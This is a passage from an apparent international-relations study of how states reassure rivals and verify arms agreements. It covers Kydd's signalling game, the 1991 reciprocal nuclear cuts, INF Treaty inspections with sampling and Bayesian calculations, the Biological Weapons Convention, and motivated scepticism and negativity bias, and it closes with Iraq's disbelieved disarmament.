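The payoffs in Kydd's game show how much this matters. Suppose that a share β of the payoff from the first step is independent of the rival's choice. For that share, a benign state gets 1 from reforming and 2/3 from refusing, while a hostile state gets 2/3 from reforming and 1 from refusing. The rest of the payoff depends on the rival as before. If the rival defects, a benign state gets β by reforming and (1 + β)/3 by refusing, so reform costs it

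**(1 + β)/3 − β = (1 − 2β)/3.**

All of this is multiplied by α, the first-step stakes. When β is 0, the loss is the same as in Kydd's original game. When β is 1/2, the loss disappears, and above that a benign state prefers to reform, however large the reform, even if it is certain its rival will take advantage. A hostile state still loses α/3 by reforming, so the smallest step that would deter it is unchanged.

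Less independence also helps. When trust is 10%, the original game allows only steps worth 20% to 25% of the main issue. If a quarter of the payoff is independent, the upper limit rises to about 57%. This could explain why Gorbachev made revolutionary changes at home while both governments were still wary of modest concessions on arms.

The argument depends on hostile states disliking the reform, but some may welcome it. A Soviet leader who wanted to resume the competition later could have supported *perestroika* because a healthier economy would pay for a stronger army. Releasing political prisoners is harder to explain that way, but it is still a less direct sign of foreign aims than a cut in the forces needed for an invasion.

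What a rival fears also affects which policies will reassure it. After Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a military coup in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. Washington adopted a "wait-and-see" policy. Park repressed Communists and began an authoritarian programme of economic reform. In October the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, reported that the new government offered "much hope", and Kennedy received Park at the White House the following month. Park's policies were illiberal, but they reassured Washington because it mainly wanted an anti-Communist ally.

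The timing of the Soviet reforms suggests that domestic reform is not a necessary first step. Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed on intermediate-range missiles at Reykjavik in October 1986, before Sakharov's release and most of the larger reforms. Economic weakness probably best explains why Gorbachev wanted to end the competition. His reforms then helped persuade Western leaders that he wanted more than a pause, and his military cuts limited what the West would lose if those leaders were wrong.

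### Reciprocal cuts in 1991

By the autumn of 1991 American leaders were less afraid of a Soviet attack than of the Soviet government losing control of its nuclear weapons. Thousands of short-range warheads were spread across a country that was breaking up, and hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and called on the Soviet Union to respond.

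Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed the commitments and extended them. Bidgood counts Bush alongside Kennedy as a president who used GRIT. Bush's approach was faster than a treaty, since the two countries had spent nine years negotiating the strategic arms agreement they signed in July 1991.

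The United States lost little by giving up these weapons, because many of them were in West Germany to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, which no longer existed. The cuts were therefore weak evidence of American aims. This mattered less than usual because both governments wanted the warheads under guard, and each could benefit without being convinced of the other's good intentions.

The initiatives included no inspections, so outsiders could confirm only some of the results. The United States reported in July 1992 that it had removed the tactical weapons from its ships. By May of that year the other former Soviet republics had sent their tactical warheads to Russia, and their governments could confirm that the warheads had gone. It is much less certain how many of them Russia then destroyed. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully carried out its commitments,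 and Russia replied that they had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Neither government had declared how many tactical warheads it held in 1991, so there was no agreed baseline for measuring the reductions.

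## Designing conduct that the other side can check

The nuclear cuts of 1991 were quick because neither government waited for a treaty, but in 2004 Washington and Moscow were still arguing about warheads that nobody had counted. A treaty that prevents such arguments takes longer because its drafters have to define what it limits and get each side to declare what it holds. They also have to agree on how each side may look for anything the other has left out, and on what happens if it finds something.

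### Defining and declaring the limited item

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their aircraft. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the difference to what governments could see from outside. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and nobody could clearly separate civil from military aviation. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and governments don't want to lose the civilian uses in order to limit the military ones.

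Drafters can sometimes limit something more visible than the weapon itself. In 1972, SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers, capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes because American satellites could reliably detect launchers but not missiles.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. A ban is in one way easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single missile proves a breach, whereas inspectors would have to find 101 to prove a breach of a ceiling of 100. But Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a ceiling of 100, because a state gains more from its first few secret weapons than from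 a few above the ceiling.

After agreeing on the definition, each side lists its holdings and where it keeps them. Any limited item found elsewhere is then a breach, whatever the explanation. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors spent the first 60 days comparing the lists with what they found. The United States carried out 114 inspections, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union carried out 31, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Such visits can confirm that declared missiles are at the listed sites, but not that the list is complete.

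### Choosing how to observe

Satellites can photograph a whole country without its permission, but they cannot see through roofs, and a mobile launcher can move at night. Exchanging data costs little, but each side sees only what the other chooses to report. Inspectors can look inside buildings, but only where and when the treaty allows.

The INF Treaty combined all three. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, and each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total over 13 years. Up to 30 inspectors also lived outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what came out of the gates.

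The Votkinsk plant was difficult to monitor because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with an almost identical first stage. American engineers designed a scanner that could distinguish the two missiles by the size of the second stage without opening the canister. Inspectors learned whether a missile was banned, but little else about it.

### Sampling sites

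Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they take a sample. Suppose a rival has declared 100 sites and, if it is cheating, keeps banned missiles at 5 of them. Inspectors choose 20 at random. They will miss the breach only if all 5 sites are among the 80 they do not visit, and the probability of that is

**(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.**

The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore about 68%.

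Suppose the inspecting government initially sees a 50% chance that its rival is cheating. Of 100 such rivals, the 50 honest ones would all pass inspection, as would about 16 of the 50 cheats. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated chance of cheating to 16 in 66, or about 24%. A denial from the rival's ambassador would have left the estimate at 50%, because a cheat would also deny cheating.

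| Sites inspected out of 100 | Chance of finding a breach | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 37% |
| 20 | 68% | 24% |
| 37 | 91% | 9% |
| 50 | 97% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that the rival cannot guess which sites inspectors will choose or remove the missiles before they arrive. It also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of sites, recognise every breach they visit, and never report a false one. If they noticed the missiles only half the time when visiting a site that held them, 20 visits would have a 41% chance of exposing the rival, and a clean result would leave suspicion at 37%. A rival that needed only one secret site would escape four times in five even if inspectors recognised every breach they visited.

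An incomplete list of sites can weaken inspections even more. If half of all cheats would hide their missiles at undeclared sites, finding no violations at 20 declared sites would lower suspicion only to 40%, and even a clean result at all 100 would lower it only to 33%. A treaty can reduce this problem by allowing visits to suspicious undeclared sites, or by monitoring a stage of production that is hard to move. New missiles from Votkinsk had to pass the inspectors at the plant's gate, wherever the army meant to put them.

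Inspections can also deter cheating. If a rival has a 68% chance of being caught, it gains on average by cheating only if success is worth more than about 2.1 times what it would lose if caught.

### Handling disputes and breaches

Coe and Vaynman's model of monitoring allows for missed breaches but not for false alarms, which real inspectors can also raise. If each visit to an innocent site carried a 1% risk of a false alarm, an honest state would face about an 18% chance of at least one over 20 visits. If the inspected state was initially thought 50% likely to be cheating, roughly one accusation in five would be wrong. The two sides therefore need somewhere to exchange explanations before either retaliates.

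The INF Treaty gave this job to a Special Verification Commission, which met 23 times between 1988 and 2001, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Some disputes were very technical. For instance, Soviet officials complained that the Votkinsk scanner recorded images a few centimetres larger than agreed.

A commission can clear up a misunderstanding but may be unable to deal with a deliberate breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually so anxious to protect an agreement that it avoids confronting violators and keeps observing the terms long after its opponents have stopped.

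Detection will do little to deter a rival that expects its violations to go unpunished. Suppose the rival in the sampling example thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will act on a discovery, and that it can keep its gains if no one does. The prize would then only need to be worth just over half the penalty, instead of 2.1 times the penalty, for cheating to benefit the rival on average. A response agreed in advance, such as the right to build as many missiles as the violator has, may be more believable than an improvised threat.

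### The INF Treaty's record

The United States destroyed 846 missiles under the treaty and the Soviet Union 1,846. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May 1991 at the Kapustin Yar test site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had sent 20 of its most experienced inspectors to watch.

Sources differ on the total number of inspections. An American official, in remarks published by the State Department's International Information Programs, said the United States had made 540 and the other parties 311. Disarmament Diplomacy gives 851 American inspections and 540 Russian ones. The official's figures are probably right, since they add up to 851 and someone may have mistaken that total for the American share.

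The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001. After that, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence.

Washington was raising concerns about Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 2013, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some long-range tests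 from fixed launchers, so each test could look lawful on its own.

In January 2019 the Russian army showed journalists and foreign officials the launch canister of its 9M729 missile, but nobody could tell the missile's range by looking at the canister. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that August.

More inspections might not have settled the dispute, because the short-notice visits had covered only sites listed under the treaty, and Russia could have kept a new missile elsewhere. The inspections were valuable for a narrower purpose, confirming that both sides had destroyed the missiles they had declared. Those missiles remained destroyed after the inspections and the treaty ended.

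### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned germs and toxins of types or in quantities that had no peaceful justification, but it had no means of checking whether states complied.

| Part of the design | INF Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Limited item | Ground-launched missiles with a set range | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose |
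| Declared holdings | Numbers and locations | None required |
| Observation | Satellites, data exchange and inspectors | Whatever a state could learn by itself |
| Disputes | A standing commission | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation created in the 1970s that appeared to make civilian medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

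In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the city, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. The West learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992.

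Years without a proven breach had therefore been weak evidence of compliance. If foreign governments had a 5% chance each year of proving that such a programme existed, a state that was cheating would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without being caught. A government that initially thought there was a 50% chance of cheating should still put it at 37% after ten years without proof.

Without inspections, Moscow could not verify Washington's conduct either. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who later became Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it.

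Inspection alone cannot explain the difference between the two treaties. Missiles are large, and few factories can make them. Germs multiply quickly in equipment that also makes vaccines, and a state can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive. An inspection system for germs would have needed to be more intrusive than the one for missiles, and might still have caught less.

Governments had reasons to keep inspectors out. In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas say that the United States passed up the chance for routine inspections in the 1990s mainly to protect its own biodefence research.

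### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman think this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. In each period a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns about the new weapon. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter secret arming only if

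**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.**

S is the value that both states save by avoiding arms and conflict, and the watcher could offer all of it as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the other state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to build the weapon.

Suppose S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher must be able to detect it at least 22% of the time. For a more skilled state with a 20% chance, the figure rises to 63%. States that can build a weapon quickly therefore need closer watching.

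Inspectors can make detection as likely as a deal requires, but an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If the inspecting state gains enough from such knowledge, it will prefer fighting to keeping the deal, so the other state will not let inspectors in. For example, if a deal needs a 63% chance of detection, but any inspections that achieve more than 50% would endanger the inspected state, the two states cannot agree even though both would benefit. Without this danger, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

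How much inspectors learn by accident depends on which sites they must visit. Verifying a ban on making nuclear explosive material requires access to large reactors and enrichment plants, which are few and hard to disguise. Verifying a ban on turning that material into bombs could require access to many military bases, because a small team could do the work quickly. Coe and Vaynman use this distinction to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants much more thoroughly than bases.

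After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government faced a severe trade-off between opening Iraq to inspectors and protecting itself. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and away from the security organisation that both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime.

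Most American leaders took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide. That inference could mislead them if the likelihood ratio was close to one, meaning that innocent governments would obstruct inspectors almost as often as guilty ones. An observer might start with a 50% suspicion and expect 90% of guilty governments to obstruct inspectors. Obstruction would then raise the suspicion to 82% if only 20% of innocent governments would do the same, but to only 56% if 70% would do so for fear of a coup.

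Between the wars, British leaders feared that France would learn from inspections how little war material Britain had, and would then stop relying on Britain's promise to help it against a German attack. British resistance to inspection helped defeat proposals for general disarmament.

In the INF negotiations, the two sides found a way around the trade-off. American negotiators at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but officials in Washington then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. The final treaty limited visits mostly to listed sites and used the scanner at Votkinsk to protect the design of permitted missiles. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

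Neutral inspectors could also help if they reported only whether a state was complying. But each side would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the other side had not recruited any of them.

### Explaining why agreements are rare

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. That is only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman.

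The arms races in the researchers' three sets of cases (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused 40% of the spending. The researchers chose cases that differed in period, weapons and type of state, and found the trade-off in all of them, but they did not measure how often it was the main obstacle across all failed negotiations.

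Some states may never get far enough in negotiations for inspection to matter. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that each may hold out for better terms. In 1955, for example, the United States did not want the disarmament treaty it was negotiating. The National Institute for Public Policy adds that hostile states will not give up weapons they think essential to their aims. These explanations are compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, but they make it less likely that better inspection technology alone would make arms control common.

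### Building trust or doing without it

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is good enough, it no longer matters whether a rival is hostile, because the monitoring state will detect and answer any cheating. Verification then replaces trust, and Keating and Ruzicka's definition of trust as the absence of hedging leads to a similar conclusion, since inspection is a form of hedging. On their view, states that came to trust each other would stop inspecting, even if they could afford to continue.

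Clean inspections are evidence of compliance. Suppose inspectors visit 20 sites each year, drawn at random from all 100, and that a cheating state would keep missiles at 5 sites throughout. A government that initially saw a 50% chance of cheating would lower its estimate to 24% after one clean year, 9% after two and 3% after three. It would surely have learned something by then, whether or not it sent the inspectors back for a fourth year.

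A state that inspects a rival may learn more about the rival's compliance than about its aims. Suppose half of all rivals are hostile, but inspections would deter nine in ten hostile states from cheating. The chance that a rival is cheating would be 5% before the first inspection and under 2% after a clean result. The chance that it is not hostile would rise only from 50% to about 52%, because most hostile states would also pass. Good inspections can therefore make an agreement safe even though they don't show whether the rival would comply without them.

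If verification only replaces trust, good conduct should last only as long as the checks and penalties do, and governments should want as many inspectors after ten years without a detected breach as they did at the start. If clean results build trust, governments should gradually accept riskier agreements or fewer checks, and a discovered breach should make them suspicious about other matters too.

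The INF Treaty's history does not clearly favour either prediction. Its yearly quota of short-notice visits fell, but the negotiators had fixed that schedule in 1987, before any inspections had produced results. The United States and the Soviet Union then limited their long-range nuclear weapons in the START treaty of 1991, which was a riskier agreement. In The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the American agency responsible for inspections credits them with "growing trust" that made later cooperation possible. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, and START also had extensive inspections, which fits the replacement view.

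Russia's alleged violation came after the inspections had ended, which also seems to support the replacement view. But by then Russia had new leaders and had regained some strength, so its aims or opportunities may have changed for reasons unrelated to the inspections.

Vaynman argues that states which expect each other to cooperate often need no formal agreement, while states that are sure a rival will cheat refuse to sign one. If political change makes a pessimistic state less sure that its rival will cheat, it may risk an agreement with strict monitoring. In her simplified example, uncertainty is greatest when a state sees a 50% chance that its rival is strongly tempted to cheat. She thinks doubts about political change in both Washington and Moscow probably helped produce the INF Treaty.

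If Vaynman is right, the arrival of inspectors can mean that trust has risen from almost nothing to a moderate level. But she also expects friendly states to add light monitoring when they become less sure of each other. An official therefore has to know how the two states regarded each other beforehand to tell whether new inspections reflect rising or falling trust.

Berzins (2004) argues in *The Puzzle of Trust in International Relations* that states build trust by monitoring risks while developing shared goals and institutions. Even then, a state has to give the other the benefit of the doubt on matters it cannot check. On this account, inspections between states that do not otherwise cooperate would produce compliance without much trust, however long they continued.

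Argentina and Brazil, which once had rival nuclear programmes, have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s. Neither now treats the other as a military threat. By Keating and Ruzicka's definition, the inspections would be evidence against trust between them. But the inspections also reassure other countries, so the two governments might continue them even if they trusted each other completely.

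## Allowing for how the other side reads a concession

Two governments often disagree about how likely a hostile state would be to make a given concession, although the calculations so far have mostly assumed that they agree. In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men within a year. When a reporter asked John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, whether he would prefer Moscow to keep those men in uniform, Dulles said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

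Dulles had some grounds for doubt, because nuclear weapons were making large armies less important. But he was also deeply committed to his view that the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. According to *Bad World* (Johnson and Tierney, 2019), he took accommodating Soviet behaviour as a sign of weakness that justified more American pressure.

An observer who counts both a concession and its refusal as evidence against a rival has prejudged the rival and is violating Bayes' rule. If Dulles would have become more suspicious had Moscow refused to cut its army, he should have become at least slightly less suspicious when it agreed to.

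### Costs that only the sender feels

Jervis pointed out that observers may not see the sacrifice an actor feels it has made. A government that scraps missiles remembers the generals' protests and the factory it had to close. Its rival sees only that some missiles are gone, and may think they were obsolete.

The government may expect its rival's trust to rise from 1/3 to 2/3, as in the first section's example. But if the rival thinks that 60% of hostile states would have scrapped the missile, rather than 20%, its trust will rise only to 40%. The government may then decide that a rival so little moved by a great sacrifice must be hostile, although the two sides disagree only about how likely a hostile state would be to scrap the missile.

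Observers also disagree about which behaviour reveals a state's aims. Some officials believe that governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home, so they treat strikes and riots in a rival country as a warning. Colleagues who reject that theory ignore the same riots. Neither group is necessarily biased, and more information about the riots would not settle their disagreement.

### Motivated scepticism and the Iran experiments

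People show motivated scepticism when they readily accept evidence that fits their beliefs and look for reasons to dismiss evidence that doesn't. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer and colleagues tested for this with two survey experiments on the American public.

The first experiment, in 2015, concerned Iran's nuclear programme. The researchers varied how far Iran offered to limit uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and how much inspection it offered to accept. Each offer had three levels, giving nine combinations. A follow-up experiment came in 2018.

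On average, the signals made respondents see Iran as more trustworthy. But they had the largest effect on cooperative internationalists, people who think their country should solve problems by working with others. These respondents needed the least reassurance to begin with. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that costly signals polarised opinion.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how an average can hide this pattern:

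| Observer | Trust before | Likelihood ratio the observer applies | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative internationalist | 60% | 4 | 86% |
| Sceptic who weighs the offer in the same way | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Motivated sceptic | 20% | 1.2 | 23% |

In a public split equally between cooperative internationalists and motivated sceptics, the offer would raise average trust from 40% to about 54%. The sceptics' trust would hardly change, so the gap between the groups would grow from 40 points to about 63. If the sceptics weighed the offer as the internationalists do, the gap would narrow slightly.

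A widening gap does not by itself prove bias. Someone who began with 2% trust would reach about 8% after applying the full ratio of 4, a much smaller rise than the internationalist's 26 points. Yarhi-Milo describes a better test, which is whether people who start with the same beliefs and uncertainty respond to a signal in the same way. Even if their responses differ, a sceptic may sincerely think, perhaps correctly, that a hostile Iran would accept almost any terms to escape sanctions, and so disagree about the ratio's denominator.

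The enrichment and inspection offers should also reassure people for different reasons. A limit on enrichment restricts what Iran may do, but a hostile Iran could accept the limit and cheat. Inspections make cheating riskier, though they add little if the agreement lets Iran enrich as much as it likes. A sceptic therefore has good reason to discount a strict limit without inspections, but less reason to discount one with intrusive inspections. But respondents were reacting to written offers, and some sceptics might have changed their minds after watching inspectors work for several years.

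*Thawing Rivalries and Fading Friendships* (Albuyeh and Paradis, 2018), another survey experiment, similarly found that people's political belief systems strongly affected how they saw another country's intentions.

Experience does not seem to make politicians judge signals more evenly than the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, studied how members of the Israeli Knesset judge signals of resolve. Both tied hands and sunk costs made a state look more resolved to the legislators, but how credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars had overstated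 the differences. Surveys of the public are therefore a better guide to leaders than critics often assume, although the Knesset study covered signals of resolve and not of peaceful aims.

### Why bad news counts for more

*Quick on the Draw*, Kim's 2022 experiment on mobilisations and withdrawals, found a different asymmetry, in which alarming acts changed Americans' minds more easily than conciliatory ones. Johnson and Tierney attribute patterns like this to negativity bias, the tendency for bad news to affect attention, judgement and memory more strongly than equally important good news.

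Much of the evidence comes from psychology. People find one angry face in a crowd of happy ones faster than one happy face in an angry crowd. In another study, researchers asked how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his own each time, before people would forgive him. The median answer was 25.

Johnson and Tierney find similar patterns in politics. A study of the Israeli-Palestinian peace process between 1995 and 2003 found that news coverage of worsening conditions significantly lowered the public's expectations, while coverage of improving conditions had no significant effect. Soviet cuts in conventional forces during the 1950s and 1960s did not improve Washington's view of Moscow's motives. Larson argues that a distrusted state must perform many cooperative acts to gain trust, which it can lose in an instant.

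One objection is that governments may be wise to worry more about threats, just as a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire. Johnson and Tierney reply that governments exaggerate threats so much that they harm themselves, through needless arms races and missed agreements. They also argue that archives contain little or no sign that leaders do this deliberately. This second argument is weaker, because officials can follow a cautious habit without writing down a reason for it.

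The earlier formula for trust separates caution from bias more clearly. A cautious government that would lose a great deal from betrayal needs more trust before it will cooperate, but a real concession should still raise its estimate of the rival's trustworthiness. Caution cannot explain an estimate that does not change at all.

Bad acts may also reveal more about a state than good ones, because hostile states often imitate good behaviour but benign states seldom seize their neighbours' towns. Suppose that 80% of benign states and 60% of hostile ones would withdraw some troops, and that 2% of benign states and 20% of hostile ones would seize a border town. A withdrawal would then multiply the odds that a state is benign by 4/3, while a seizure would divide them by 10. Even for an unbiased observer, it would take about eight withdrawals to make up for one seizure.

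Laboratory studies avoid this problem by matching good and bad stimuli for strength, but they mostly use faces, words and pictures, which are very different from troop movements. The evidence that people have a negativity bias is strong, but it's harder to say how much of the suspicion between governments comes from it. Whatever the cause, a government that wants to reassure a rival should expect to gain trust slowly and lose it suddenly.

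Domestic politics adds to the asymmetry. The political scientist Miroslav Nincic found that during the Cold War, American leaders faced far harsher penalties for underreacting to a Soviet threat than for overreacting to one. An official who privately believes a concession is sincere may therefore refuse to say so.

### Leaders and their intelligence services

A government also contains more than one observer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines the evidence that leaders and intelligence services use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Costly signalling theory predicts that both will watch for acts that require sacrifice or are binding, such as leaving a foreign war or joining an international organisation with real powers. Theories that emphasise military strength predict that both will watch changes in the adversary's forces.

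Yarhi-Milo proposed selective attention instead, meaning that observers notice some kinds of evidence and neglect others because of their own beliefs and their organisation's habits. She expected leaders to favour vivid information, especially their impressions of people they had met, and to interpret it through their own theories of how states behave. She expected intelligence services to judge intentions largely from data on weapons, because they spend years collecting those data and become expert at interpreting them.

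She tested these ideas on American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, she found that selective attention fitted the cases better than the other two explanations.

A concession can therefore persuade one part of a government without persuading another. A withdrawal of tank divisions may change the intelligence service's estimate without persuading the president, while a warm summit may persuade the president but not the intelligence service. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, and vivid evidence can mislead. Johnson and Tierney suggest that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain may have underestimated the danger from Hitler partly because he relied too much on their personal meetings.

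Leaders and analysts eventually have to discuss the evidence together. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on how groups judge an adversary's resolve. Groups made significantly higher initial estimates than individuals and revised them less in response to new information. The researchers suggest that first impressions may matter more in small groups than any later signal, costly or not. The experiment covered only resolve, so groups may not be as stubborn about whether a rival is benign, but a late concession could easily meet the same resistance.

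Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, found groups as prone as individuals to several biases linked to hawkish choices, including reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones, so a more varied committee may not reduce these biases.

The advisers' general outlook seems to matter. Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after controlling for the president's own views. But presidents choose their advisers and decide who attends meetings, so the advisers' influence is hard to isolate completely.

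### Iraq's disbelieved disarmament

After the 1991 Gulf War the United Nations ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed most of the rest without inspectors and kept few records. It admitted this in 1992 but could not prove how much it had destroyed.

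Iraq also denied for years that it had produced biological weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted much more and handed over many documents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had hidden a great deal from them but had destroyed all its banned weapons.

In an August 2002 speech, US Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as evidence that inspections had missed important parts of the programme. He did not mention Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone. Kamel could have been lying about that, but he had the same knowledge and motives throughout his testimony, so an official who believed only the alarming half needed a reason to doubt the rest.

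American intelligence agencies told Congress in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors returned in November after a four-year absence and conducted more than 700 inspections before they left the following March. They found no stockpiles but ruled that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range. When Iraq agreed to destroy those missiles, President George W. Bush called them the tip of the iceberg. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpiles in 2003.

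Much of the disbelief was Iraq's own doing. A government cannot reassure anyone by secretly destroying weapons it has not admitted to having. Iraq's earlier lies also gave observers good reason to doubt its later declarations, even true ones. Saddam had reasons to leave some uncertainty. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

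Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) puts more weight on confusion and fear within the regime. Iraqi leaders worried that admitting past violations would bring more punishment, and struggled to make their officials cooperate with inspectors. An outsider could easily have mistaken that disorder for a deliberate plan to hide weapons.

South Africa's experience suggests that secret disarmament can be credible. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that his country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them without telling anyone. South Africa gave international inspectors access to former weapons sites and to the old operating records of its enrichment plant, and they found its account consistent with the evidence. South Africa was also ending apartheid and had no recent history of deceiving inspectors about disarmament, so its task was easier than Iraq's.

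Iraq's concealment can explain why observers were suspicious in 2002, but not how they treated the inspections that followed. Suppose a fair-minded official began with an 80% suspicion that Iraq had stockpiles, and thought there was a 30% chance that 700 inspections would miss them. Finding nothing should have lowered the suspicion to about 55%. In January 2003, however, Donald Rumsfeld said that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. If officials would have taken a discovery as proof of guilt, the lack of one had to count at least slightly in Iraq's favour.

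Groups and organisations seem to have made this worse. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that analysts had suffered from "groupthink" and interpreted ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons programmes. Jervis, who later reviewed the episode, thought the analysts had reached a plausible conclusion but were far too confident in it.

There were other obstacles to peace besides bias. An official who lowered his suspicion to 55% might still have supported the invasion if he thought hidden weapons were dangerous enough. Many American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. Albright said in 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq had complied on weapons, and a 1998 law made it official American policy to remove Saddam's government. Saddam therefore had little reason to expect that convincing Washington he had no hidden weapons would save him.

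### Fitting the concession to its audience

A government planning a concession should first find out whose disbelief could block a response. In the United States, approving a treaty takes two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. A concession that impresses 60 senators and leaves 40 unmoved will raise average trust, but the treaty will still fail. The government would do better with an act that impresses the seven least hostile doubters, even if it impresses no one else.

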